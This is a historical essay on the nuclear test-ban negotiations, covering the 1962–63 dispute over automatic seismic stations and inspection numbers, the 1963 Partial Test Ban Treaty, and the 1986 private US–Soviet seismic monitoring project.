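By November there were public hints that Moscow would adopt the plan. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the House of Commons that only a very large number of automatic stations would make a real difference, and that a host country might interfere with them (The Press, *A-Test Ban*, 1962).

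The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which included eight countries outside the two alliances, resumed in Geneva on 26 November. On 3 December the Soviet delegation proposed using automatic stations to monitor underground tests. It soon became clear that the Soviet government wanted the stations to replace both supervised control posts and inspections. Britain and the United States wanted experts to examine the details, but the Soviet Union wanted agreement in principle first, much as it had in 1958.

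On 10 December the Soviet side named three sites, near Yakutsk, Kokchetav and Badaibo. It also agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace the equipment, provided they travelled on Soviet aircraft. It had not agreed to let any foreigners into the country to monitor a ban since November 1961.

Nine days later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two to three inspections a year in earthquake regions, along with the three stations. He wanted to ban cameras and have Soviet crews fly the inspectors in aircraft with screened windows. Kennedy was "exhilarated", according to his aide Arthur Schlesinger. In his reply of 28 December, Kennedy objected that the three sites were outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would help to detect tremors there but do little to identify them. He wanted several stations around Kamchatka and Tashkent, and suggested putting others in Japan,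 Pakistan and Afghanistan to reduce the number on Soviet soil. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of his three stations and to allow inspections outside earthquake regions.

The two governments then held ten private meetings in New York and Washington between 14 and 31 January 1963, and Britain joined partway through. William Foster, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led for the United States, and Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, led for the Soviet Union. The table compares the two governments' positions on inspections and automatic stations before, during and after the talks.

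| Period | Inspections a year: US | Inspections a year: USSR | Automatic stations: US | Automatic stations: USSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before autumn 1962 | 12–20 | none since November 1961 | – | – |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 | more than 3 | 3 |
| January 1963 | 8–10 | 2–3 | 10, then 7 | 3 |
| From February 1963 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

The negotiators made some progress. They exchanged lists of existing seismic stations (73 Soviet and 76 American) and agreed that each country would run its own stations and send the data to an international centre. They also agreed on three sites in each country for automatic stations. The Western side stopped insisting on international supervision of the ordinary stations, which the US government had still wanted in November.

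But they could not agree on how many inspections the new stations would make unnecessary. Fedorenko asked for figures on 16 January, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Foster doubted that any exact formula existed and said the number depended partly on political judgement. He said three inspections were too few because the United States would have to save one until almost the end of the year to deter late cheating, leaving only two for the other months. The Soviet side refused to discuss how inspections would work until the Americans accepted its number.

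At the same meeting, Foster announced that the United States would soon carry out an underground test in Nevada. Fedorenko asked whether the talks were a cover for more testing. Kennedy postponed the Nevada tests on 26 January, but the Soviet Union ended the private talks five days later and moved the subject back to Geneva. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that American officials thought the Soviet Union still wanted a treaty and hoped the other countries at Geneva would press Washington for better terms.

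### How a remark became an offer

By then the Soviet government was accusing the Americans of bad faith, because it believed they had already said two or three inspections would be enough. It cited two conversations from the previous autumn.

The first was between Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, and Vasilii Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. Khrushchev wrote that on 30 October Dean had called two to four inspections sufficient. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied it. By his account, Kuznetsov asked in late October whether two or three would be enough, and he replied "emphatically no". Kuznetsov later reminded Dean that he had mentioned a "small" number, so on 7 November Dean explained what he had meant. He said American policy had been to inspect about one in five unidentified events. That meant twelve inspections a year if there were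 60 such events, the most that Soviet scientists counted, and twenty if there were 100. Better instruments now allowed a lower number, but one nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. Dean wrote this account more than three months later, when he had his reputation to defend, but Kennedy had given the same figures in December.

The second conversation was less formal and did more damage. In late October Wiesner met privately in Washington with Fedorov, whom he knew from Pugwash. He said that if the Soviet Union returned to its earlier position and accepted a small number of inspections, he was confident that the United States could reduce its demand, then at least twelve. Jacobson and Stein say he only wanted to restart the negotiations and did not mean that three or four would be enough. But the earlier Soviet position had been three, so Fedorov could reasonably have understood that three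 would secure a treaty. At the London conference, some American scientists had also said privately that the West would settle for very few inspections.

Khrushchev later told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had used these reports to persuade his Council of Ministers to offer three inspections again. He said he felt betrayed when the Americans asked for more, and could not ask his colleagues for another concession. This account suited him because it put the blame for the deadlock on the Americans. It is also hard to believe that he still misunderstood the American position in January, because Kennedy had corrected him in writing on 28 December. But it is plausible that he made the December offer partly because of a misunderstanding, and some American officials conceded that the Soviet side might have "honestly misunderstood".

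Wiesner's two roles made his remark especially easy to misread. Fedorov knew him both as a fellow scientist and as an adviser to the president, so an informal opinion could sound like a message from Kennedy. An official negotiator usually gives a figure under instructions and leaves a record that both governments can check. At Geneva the Americans could deny the Soviet version of Dean's talks, but they never denied the Soviet version of Wiesner's. This hurt them with the eight non-aligned countries, to whom Wiesner had also explained the American technical case.

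Private remarks by government officials also caused this kind of trouble. *Meeting on the Soviet Union*, another edition of the White House transcript, notes that Soviet leaders had apparently misread a remark by the president's brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador as meaning that Washington would accept a long moratorium.

### Wiesner's advice to Kennedy

Wiesner was more cautious about the stations in writing. In late 1962 he told Kennedy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, that they could not replace inspections. Existing plans would leave about 75 Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.0 unidentified. A hundred well-placed automatic stations might reduce this to 20, and six to ten could achieve about half that reduction. Adding more than a hundred would hardly help, because the remaining 20 earthquakes would look just like explosions.

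His figures show how far apart the two sides were. Half the improvement would leave about 47 unidentified events. Dean's rule of one inspection for every five events would then require nine or ten inspections, close to what Washington was asking for. With a hundred stations, the number of inspections would fall to four, close to what Khrushchev was offering. But he was offering only three stations, and at first in the wrong places.

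The stations would also need inspecting. Wiesner thought engineers could probably make the equipment tamper-proof, but the Soviet Union might install it in a way that made an explosion look like an earthquake. He calculated that if one station in ten was faulty, ten random visits a year would have about two chances in three of finding at least one. His calculation is correct (1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65), but ten visits were as many as the inspections the stations were supposed to replace. The visits would be less intrusive, because the Soviet government would have chosen the sites. Even so, he advised Kennedy to be ready to discuss the plan but not to propose it.

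Wiesner also wrote that he could not imagine fewer than three inspections being reasonable under any system. He was far from endorsing three, but the number was below the official demand of eight to ten, and he later argued that five would be enough. Fedorov may have noticed a real difference between Wiesner's position and his government's.

By the spring of 1963 the stations mattered less. Kennedy and Macmillan called the disagreement over them "fairly narrow" in a joint message to Khrushchev, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. In a later memorandum, Wiesner told Kennedy that the stations would add "relatively little" to the monitoring system and complicate it considerably. He was willing to accept the Soviet offer of three or drop them altogether. Experts had told a congressional committee in March that the stations might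 improve identification by anything from 15 to 60 per cent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1963). Wiesner's view also seems to clash with his own earlier estimate that a few stations could resolve about a third of the unidentified events. But he was now asking what would deter cheating, and he thought national instruments outside the Soviet Union already provided most of that deterrence.

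He suggested a different compromise, in which Khrushchev would keep his limit of three inspections a year for the whole country but allow two more in the Kurile Islands alone. About 73 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in Kamchatka and the Kuriles, remote areas with few military secrets. Wiesner thought the arrangement would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere.

### Did the proposal change Soviet policy?

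The 1962 proposal probably changed what the Soviet government offered on monitoring stations. Khrushchev took up the idea before the Cuban missile crisis, so the crisis cannot explain his interest in it. His delegates then officially proposed the stations and agreed to let foreigners service them. The speed fits Evangelista's argument that a proposal can move quickly once it reaches a Soviet leader. The Soviet government may itself have planted the idea in London, but Bullard and Penney's involvement makes that less likely.

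The scientists' plan is a weaker explanation for the offer of inspections. Khrushchev was returning to a number he had offered in 1960, and by December he had other reasons to do so. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* shows that he and Kennedy wrote to each other on 28 October about making progress on disarmament after the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev said he was making the offer to satisfy the US Senate, and later cited statements by Dean and Wiesner. The stations made it easier to present the offer as a compromise, but he did not raise his limit when the Americans asked for more stations or explained what three stations could not do.

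The proposal did little to divert the talks. The negotiators spent time on sites and equipment in January, but they were already deadlocked over inspections, and their agreement on national stations settled one old dispute. The loose talk about "very few" inspections probably did more harm, by leading Khrushchev to expect a treaty on terms Kennedy had not agreed to.

British Pugwash (2025) claims that the London meeting and the discussions after it influenced the signing of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Any influence must have been indirect, because the treaty did not ban underground tests and so did not require the stations.

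## How much did scientists cause the 1963 treaty?

Before the three powers signed the partial ban in August 1963, both sides had proposed one, and each had turned down the other's version.

### Four years of offers

McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had wanted since December 1958 to ban only atmospheric tests. When he pressed the idea on Dulles at the end of January 1959, Dulles called it politically impossible. He thought Moscow could use it as a reason to break off the talks, and Washington would get all the blame. But by March Dulles was in hospital, and in April Eisenhower made an offer close to McCone's plan. The partial ban entered American policy through an agency that wanted to go on testing, and McCone's main argument for it was that the experts' monitoring system did not work well enough for underground tests.

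| Date | Offer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April 1959 | Eisenhower proposes to ban tests in the oceans and in the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. | Khrushchev objects that the Americans would go on testing underground and in space. |
| 3 September 1961 | Kennedy and Macmillan propose an atmospheric ban, which each country would monitor for itself. | Khrushchev, who has just resumed testing, refuses. |
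| November 1961 | The Soviet Union proposes a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water, with an open-ended halt to underground tests. | The West refuses because nobody would monitor the halt. |
| 27 August 1962 | The United States and Britain propose a ban in the same three environments, without a halt underground. | The Soviet Union refuses because underground tests could continue. |
| 2 July 1963 | Khrushchev proposes a ban in the three environments and no longer insists on a halt underground. | American officials accept the next day. |

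The last two offers were practically the same, so any explanation of the treaty has to account for both the Western draft of 1962 and Khrushchev's change of mind a year later. Scientists contributed much more to the draft than to his change of mind.

In the spring of 1962, after both superpowers had resumed testing, radioactivity rose significantly around the world. Several scientists warned that iodine-131 had reached dangerous levels and that governments might have to protect the milk supply. Richards and Zavales count this among the reasons for growing American support for an atmospheric ban. They add that the United States had less need to test in the atmosphere because it now planned to aim at Soviet weapons, and this did not require very large warheads. McNamara told Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the country keep testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating.

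The Defense Department released the first results of Project Vela on 7 July. A week later Dean, the American negotiator, reportedly said at Geneva airport that the West might not need monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union. According to the Office of the Historian, Washington told him the same day that it had made no such decision. But the results made the Americans confident enough to offer two new draft treaties in August. One was comprehensive and required fewer inspections than before. The other, a fallback, was the partial ban, which had no control system. It also prohibited any explosion that sent radioactive debris across the testing country's borders, so that a government could not cover a bomb with a little earth and call the test underground.

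### Ten days in Moscow

Khrushchev received W. Averell Harriman, a veteran American diplomat, and Lord Hailsham, the British science minister, on 15 July 1963. They first raised a comprehensive ban, and he withdrew every concession he had made on inspection. He compared their offer of safeguards against spying to a cat's promise not to eat mice. He would accept only a ban in three environments, which settled the main question on the first day.

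Harriman's delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press. The Americans tried to arrange for him to meet Soviet seismologists, but heard that all of them were away from Moscow or otherwise unavailable. Five years earlier, the Soviet government had sent scientists to Geneva for seven weeks to discuss how to detect underground tests. It had now chosen a treaty that did not depend on seismology, so it had little reason to make its seismologists available.

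The negotiators argued instead about how a country could leave the treaty. The Americans wanted the withdrawal clause to mention nuclear explosions, mainly with China in mind. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused. Burr and Montford suggest he did not want to seem under American pressure to do something about the Chinese bomb. The two sides settled on the wording "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty. They also dropped an article allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use to dig canals. Otherwise the text they initialled on 25 July was almost identical to the Western draft of the previous August. It had five short articles and no verification clause.

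### Did the experts succeed or fail?

Governments could monitor most of what the treaty banned with their own instruments. This was arguably a success for the experts. In 1958 they had agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea, and this showed leaders which part of the problem they could settle at once. But the experts' main project, a worldwide network of about 170 control posts under an international organisation, was never built, and the treaty did not need it.

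The less flattering view fits the evidence better. The United States had been detecting Soviet atmospheric tests since 1949, so it did not need a conference to learn that this was possible. And McCone had proposed leaving underground tests out because the Geneva system seemed too weak to detect them. The experts did help to separate the easier problem of detecting atmospheric tests from the harder one of detecting underground tests, but largely because they failed to agree on the underground tests.

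The treaty did not exactly match what instruments could detect, either. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, concluded that tests in outer space would be difficult to detect, but the treaty banned them anyway. American officials accepted a gap in detection in space that they had refused to accept underground. They probably thought cheating in space was less likely, and the weapons laboratories cared much more about continuing to test underground than in space. After the signing, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted surveillance satellites partly to show that the United States meant to police the ban.

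Better seismology might not have produced a full ban in 1963. Richards and Zavales conclude that Congress would probably not have supported a comprehensive treaty, no matter how many inspections the Soviet Union accepted.

### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

Khrushchev refused to consider a partial ban until late spring 1963. In mid-June he mentioned the possibility to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, and on 2 July he announced his offer in East Berlin.

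The Cuban missile crisis "sobered both sides, at least temporarily" (von Hippel, 2017), which helps to explain why both leaders wanted an agreement. But Khrushchev held out for a comprehensive ban for more than seven months after the crisis, so something else must have persuaded him to accept a partial one.

The most obvious explanation for Khrushchev's acceptance of a partial ban is the deadlock over inspections. In March he told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection to his offer of two or three. The KGB had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who had been passing military secrets to the West, which may have made Khrushchev more worried than usual about spies. Once he had ruled out further concessions, a partial ban was the only kind he could get.

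Of the possible causes, the Soviet Union's quarrel with China best fits the treaty's timing. The quarrel was in the open by the summer of 1963, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow for bitter talks at about the same time as Harriman. In June, the British ambassador in Washington had predicted that the chances of a test ban would depend on those talks. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to isolate China as the one country that refused to cooperate. Khrushchev dismissed American hints that he should fear a Chinese bomb, but Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador at a reception that the treaty would let Moscow "call [Beijing] to account" when China first tested one.

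Kennedy worried mainly about the spread of nuclear weapons in general. In March he had warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s. The Soviet government was especially afraid of a West German bomb. But several American officials doubted that a partial ban would help much, since a new nuclear power could develop its weapons through underground tests. Concern about new nuclear states therefore explains both governments' interest in a test ban better than it explains their choice of a partial one.

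American diplomats had also given the Soviet Union a military reason to accept. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a top-secret account of the events before Harriman's mission, reports that Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson had discussed a partial ban with the Soviet ambassador by 13 June. They told him that the United States was ahead in tactical nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could catch up under such a treaty. Thompson may also have suggested a tacit understanding that the Americans would hold back on underground testing unless the Soviets overdid theirs, but records conflict on whether he did.

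Public fear of fallout helps explain why a treaty that let testing continue was worth signing. It cannot explain the date, because it had not suddenly increased that June. Khrushchev believed that a ban in three environments would satisfy world opinion. It could do so only because people objected to fallout more than to testing itself, an attitude that fallout researchers had helped to create.

### Sakharov's suggestion

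Some accounts give Sakharov, a Soviet weapons scientist, much of the credit for Khrushchev's decision. In an autobiographical essay in The New York Review of Books, Sakharov recalled that in 1962 a friend told him that banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would deal with both contamination and monitoring. Sakharov took the idea to the minister in charge of the atomic industry. He acknowledged that Eisenhower had proposed something similar earlier, and claimed only that his own initiative was possibly "of help".

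Others have claimed more for Sakharov. AIP credits him with convincing Soviet leaders to accept the American proposal. sakharov.space goes further, saying that a breakthrough became possible only after he persuaded Khrushchev. *Sakharov and the Nuclear Test Ban* (2018), by an American scientist who helped shape US policy, calls his role "major, perhaps crucial".

The friend was Viktor Adamskii, a physicist who worked under Sakharov at the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16. According to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, the conversation took place in spring 1963, and Adamskii wrote a memorandum to Khrushchev that Sakharov helped deliver to the leadership. In his own account, *Dear Mr. Krushchev*, Adamskii describes colleagues at the laboratory who were deeply concerned about fallout and tried to persuade Soviet leaders to accept a ban that exempted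 underground tests.

How much Sakharov could have influenced the treaty depends on when he went to the minister. If he went in 1962, his government either rejected the Western draft soon after hearing from him or waited many months before acting on his advice. If he went in the spring of 1963, he did so shortly before Khrushchev changed course and could have contributed to that change. Either way, Khrushchev already knew of the idea, having refused it from Eisenhower, Kennedy and Macmillan.

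The two physicists could add the support of people who designed Soviet bombs, which may have been useful to a leader whose generals wanted to keep testing. But Sakharov had a poor record of persuading Khrushchev, having failed to prevent the tests of 1961. In September 1962 he tried to stop one of two nearly identical tests, even offering to give up the one planned by his own laboratory. The minister secretly moved the second explosion forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere. Sakharov and Adamskii probably made Khrushchev's decision a little easier. Showing that they caused it would require a dated copy of the memorandum and some evidence of how Khrushchev reacted to it.

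### The Senate and the four safeguards

Kennedy thought he needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and most scientists to get the treaty through the Senate. The scientists disagreed, as usual. Teller told the senators that if they consented to the treaty, they would "have given away the future safety of this country." John Foster, the director of Livermore, also urged them to reject it. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it on condition that the government carry out a vigorous programme of underground tests. Bethe regretted that the treaty was not comprehensive but called it a useful first step.

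The Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons, and feared that "euphoria" over the treaty would weaken Western vigilance. They also expected it to worsen the split between Moscow and Beijing, which they counted as an advantage. They gave their approval on condition that the government adopt four safeguards:

- an extensive programme of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories with continuing research programmes;
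- readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and monitoring other countries' nuclear activities.

Kennedy agreed. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, fourteen more than the two-thirds it needed. Years of campaigning had made the treaty popular, and the Chiefs' approval removed the most dangerous opposition. The scientists' testimony probably mattered less, since a senator could find a leading physicist to support either vote.

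Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought the safeguards "a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". They committed the government to the underground testing that supporters of a full ban had wanted to stop. The Commission and its successors also kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff ready for atmospheric tests until 1993, at a total cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion. If Thompson had really hinted to the Soviet ambassador that the Americans would restrain their underground testing, the Soviets had reason to feel misled. The official who described those contacts thought they must see the safeguards as "a low blow".

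France and China refused to sign. Kennedy hinted to the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the United States might help France develop its weapons without atmospheric tests, but de Gaulle declined. France later held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. So the treaty did not stop either country from becoming a full nuclear power, although concern about new nuclear states had been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting it.

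### Would there have been a treaty without the scientists?

Nobody can rerun the negotiations, but competing claims about the scientists' influence are easier to compare as rough odds that the three powers would have signed a similar treaty by the end of 1965 without it.

**Without fallout research**, the chance of a treaty would have been perhaps one in three. The *Lucky Dragon* incident would still have caused an outcry, but people far from the test sites would have had much less reason to join in. Laboratories would have had less reason to learn to test underground, and without that alternative an atmospheric ban would have meant giving up testing altogether, which the Joint Chiefs would have fought. Sakharov would not have had his main motive for opposing tests. It is fairly safe to say that the treaty would have been less likely, but the figure is much less certain, because China and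 the fear of new nuclear states would still have given both leaders reasons to want some kind of ban.

**Without the Geneva conference of 1958**, the treaty would still have had perhaps a three in five chance. This is the least certain of the estimates, because the conference both helped and hindered the treaty. It led to formal negotiations, and over years of contact each government learned what the other would refuse. But it also made a comprehensive ban look achievable, which may have delayed the partial one. When Eisenhower offered a partial ban in the spring of 1959, Khrushchev could dismiss it by insisting that governments could police every kind of test, a claim that the conference's report had made more plausible. Without the report, the two leaders might have agreed on a partial ban sooner, or might never have started serious talks.

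**Without Pugwash**, the chance of a treaty was still about nine in ten, and this is the firmest of the estimates. American officials had proposed a partial ban since 1959 without help from the conferences. The best-known Pugwash contribution, the black boxes, concerned underground tests, which the treaty left out. In 1963 messages went through ambassadors, letters between the leaders, and Norman Cousins, the editor who met Khrushchev privately and influenced Kennedy's conciliatory speech of 10 June. Pugwash may have made Soviet scientists and officials more willing to trust Western proposals, which would leave few traces in the records. A Soviet document showing that Pugwash members had argued for a partial ban in the spring of 1963 would be evidence that the conferences mattered considerably more than this estimate implies. Sakharov, the Soviet scientist with the best claim to have argued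 for one, had never attended a conference, because his government would not let a weapons designer go.

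## Did joint seismic monitoring in the 1980s revive the full ban?

The 1963 treaty did not ban underground testing, and in the next twenty years the three powers came close to banning it only once, in talks under President Carter. During them, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to have ten tamper-proof seismic stations on its territory. The talks lapsed after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, according to a Russian history of the 1980s monitoring project, *Советско-американский проект по мониторингу подземных ядерных испытаний* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018). The Reagan administration refused to resume them. It said that it needed to keep testing, that nobody could verify a ban, and that the Soviet Union had repeatedly broken the 150-kiloton limit of 1974. Seismologists could address verification and the alleged cheating, but not whether the United States needed to test.

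### Velikhov and the Committee of Soviet Scientists

In March 1983 Reagan announced his plan for a missile defence in space. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, responded by organising the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Roald Sagdeev, director of the Academy's space research institute, was one of his deputies. Velikhov later told Spencer, in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, that he had founded the committee because groups such as the Federation of American Scientists did not want to work with the official Academy. These groups had been boycotting Soviet science since the government exiled Sakharov. The new committee was still part of the Academy, but the Federation accepted it and visits began. Frank von Hippel, the Federation's chairman, first met Velikhov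 in 1983.

In December 1984 the Party's Central Committee asked Velikhov to accompany Mikhail Gorbachev on a trip to Britain. Three months later Gorbachev was leading the Soviet Union. Von Hippel wrote in Physics Today (2013) that the Americans had not known Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's "brain trust". They had spent more than a year cultivating Velikhov, and it was partly luck that he turned out to have influence with the new leader.

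### How the agreement came about

Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985. That October, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own privately funded laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it", he said (quoted in von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*). Von Hippel offered to look for Western groups that might take part.

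Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), had much the same idea independently, as he describes in Columbia University's *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026). He had been trying to count secret American tests and realized that seismic stations just outside the Nevada Test Site could detect small ones. Nobody would pay to monitor only the United States, so a colleague suggested monitoring both countries. In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev. The letters were abandoned because a Soviet diplomat insisted that they also call on Reagan to join the moratorium.

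In April von Hippel went to Moscow with Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international group of legislators, to urge the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, to continue the moratorium. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) recounts that he then visited Velikhov, who greeted him with "Got any ideas?" and proposed inviting the interested groups to Moscow. At the workshop in May, only NRDC was free to act. The parliamentarians would monitor a moratorium only if the United States joined it.

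On 28 May Velikhov and Adrian DeWind, the lawyer who chaired NRDC's board, signed an agreement to put three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC had no seismologists, so Charles Archambeau, an expert on detecting tests who had been advising the parliamentarians, recruited some. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million, and Cochran recalled getting half a million dollars from each of three foundations at a single meeting. Cochran and DeWind had briefed the State Department before they left for Moscow, and it neither endorsed the project nor told them not to go.

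### Who opened the test site?

The participants disagree about whether Velikhov had permission. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, says in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that Velikhov signed without clearance from Gorbachev or the Politburo. In the 2026 account, he sought government approval over a weekend. Velikhov told Spencer that he had discussed the idea with Gorbachev and Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, before he went to Copenhagen; formal permission came later.

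The Americans landed in Moscow on 3 July with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they could not go on to Kazakhstan. Cochran got them permission to continue by signing a memorandum that recording nuclear weapons tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". This was a large concession for a project meant to show that seismologists could monitor tests, though it had little practical effect while the Soviet Union was not testing. Meanwhile, some members of the Politburo wanted more study and complained that the Americans were offering nothing in return. In Columbia University's *Frank von Hippel Oral History*, von Hippel repeats Velikhov's story that when Gorbachev began to waver, Velikhov told him, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

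A document from the Party's archives suggests that this was less risky than it sounds. The Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) approved the agreement on 9 July, the day the Americans established their first station. It put Velikhov in charge and ordered the propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and a television report. It also accepted the recommendations of a memorandum dated 25 June, whose signatories included the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, and Efim Slavsky, who ran the nuclear weapons industry. So the officials most likely to object had signed the memorandum a week before the Americans arrived. They may have done so grudgingly, and Velikhov remembered the defence ministry as hostile. Still, he was probably acting only a few days before formal approval, on a policy he knew Gorbachev favoured.

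Historians outside the project give the scientists some credit but do not settle how much. Evangelista lists the acceptance of intrusive inspections among the "successes and partial successes" of the transnational movement, but does not say whether it was a full or partial success. Amramina and Pilipenko cite Barth's 2006 study of the scientists, *Catalysts of Change*, for the view that the project gave Gorbachev a chance to show Washington he was serious. His government also accepted foreign inspection of military exercises in Europe in September 1986, and of missile bases in 1987. Neither decision depended on seismologists, which suggests that he had changed his mind about inspection in general.

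The view that Gorbachev decided first is therefore the stronger one, with two qualifications. The Reagan administration would not monitor a moratorium it had refused to join, so Gorbachev needed a private American partner to do the monitoring. And if Velikhov helped to persuade him in 1985, then a scientist influenced the decision itself. A record of their conversation before Copenhagen would help to settle whether Velikhov did.

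The monitoring did less for the moratorium. Gorbachev first announced a moratorium lasting only until the end of 1985, so he had already extended it before the agreement with NRDC. Von Hippel thinks Velikhov wanted the stations partly to help him argue against Politburo members who were impatient to test again. The stations may have contributed to the last extension, in August 1986, but the Chernobyl disaster that April had also strengthened the case for restraint. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, while the stations were in place.

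### What the instruments recorded

The three Soviet stations, Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, formed a triangle around the Semipalatinsk test site, each 200 to 300 kilometres away. Berger, Brune and colleagues describe in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987) how they began with portable instruments on the surface while Soviet crews drilled boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, where there is less noise. The permanent equipment could record vibrations of up to 100 hertz, a far higher frequency than seismologists normally use to study earthquakes.

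High frequencies matter because explosions are relatively rich in them. The account of 2026 describes a Norwegian station's record from September 1979 in which a distant earthquake dominates between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, but a half-kiloton Soviet test stands out as a sharp spike between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. High frequencies also make decoupling less effective at hiding a test. In a 1966 American experiment, a salt cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 60 at 1 to 2 hertz, where theory had predicted about 200, and by even less at 10 to 30 hertz.

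At first there were no nuclear explosions to record, because the Soviet Union was not testing. *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) still quotes Jonathan Berger, who led the American field team, as pleased with the data. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to produce their own signals, according to Cochran's *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*. Velikhov reports in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World* that a ten-ton explosion could be reliably detected up to 650 kilometres away in the Soviet Union, but only 300 in the United States. A Soviet station could therefore cover almost five times the area.

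The cause was the difference in rock between the two test sites, which could also make legal Soviet tests look like violations. By the later formulas for the two sites, a legal 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, which in Nevada would indicate about 470 kilotons. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would therefore report a gross violation. American officials corrected for the difference, but seismologists disagreed about how large the correction should be. Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that the Soviet Union never broke the limit at Semipalatinsk, though the calculation also used measurements from two nuclear explosions that the governments arranged in 1988.

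They add that little of this surprised specialists. Seismologists who took part told them that experts in both countries already knew about the difference in the rock. Soviet censors had been cutting articles on the alleged violations out of Western journals, including articles that defended the Soviet Union. The main result, in their view, was a public demonstration. That claim is modest for a member of the institute that ran the Soviet side, and it is probably right.

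The demonstration also had a limit that its supporters tended to overlook. Three stations around a known test site can monitor that site, but a full ban requires monitoring the whole country. A British researcher estimated that this would take 25 stations across the Soviet Union, according to Peace Magazine's *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union*. Although the experiment could not prove that such a network would work, it showed that the Soviet government would let foreigners install one.

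### Nevada and the official alternative

The Soviet seismologists had a harder time in the United States. The administration would let them near the Nevada sites only if they first watched a demonstration of CORRTEX, a Los Alamos method for measuring the yield of an explosion. Engineers lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and time the shock wave as it spreads. CORRTEX could help police the 150-kiloton limit, but it works poorly below about 75 kilotons. It also could not catch a secret test, because it requires the testing country to say where and when it will explode the bomb.

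The Soviet team declined, so it could not enter Nevada and had to choose its sites from California in November 1986. Stations at Nelson, Troy Canyon and Deep Springs began operating in early 1988. Velikhov said he got permission for the Soviet scientists by complaining to Charles Wick, the head of the US Information Agency, that Reagan favoured private initiative but was obstructing a private project. Wick told him to write to Reagan and took the letter himself. In his 1989 article, Velikhov instead stressed that two opponents at the Pentagon, Caspar Weinberger and Richard Perle, had resigned.

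In 1988 the governments ran a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Paine saw this as an attempt to take the subject away from the private scientists, and says one could almost call it "the two nuclear weapons establishments colluding with one another". That view has some merit, since the experiment served the 1974 treaty, which allowed testing to continue. But the experiment also led to a protocol in June 1990 that provided for inspections and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country. Both countries then ratified the treaty. The private project had no comparable result by then.

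### From the House vote to the 1992 law

Paine had meanwhile drafted a measure for Representative Edward Markey to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union also refrained from them. The condition was meant to answer the usual charge of unilateral disarmament. As members went in to vote on 8 August 1986, they walked past a display he had set up about the American seismologists in Kazakhstan. The House passed the measure, its first binding moratorium on testing. House and Senate negotiators dropped it that autumn, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland.

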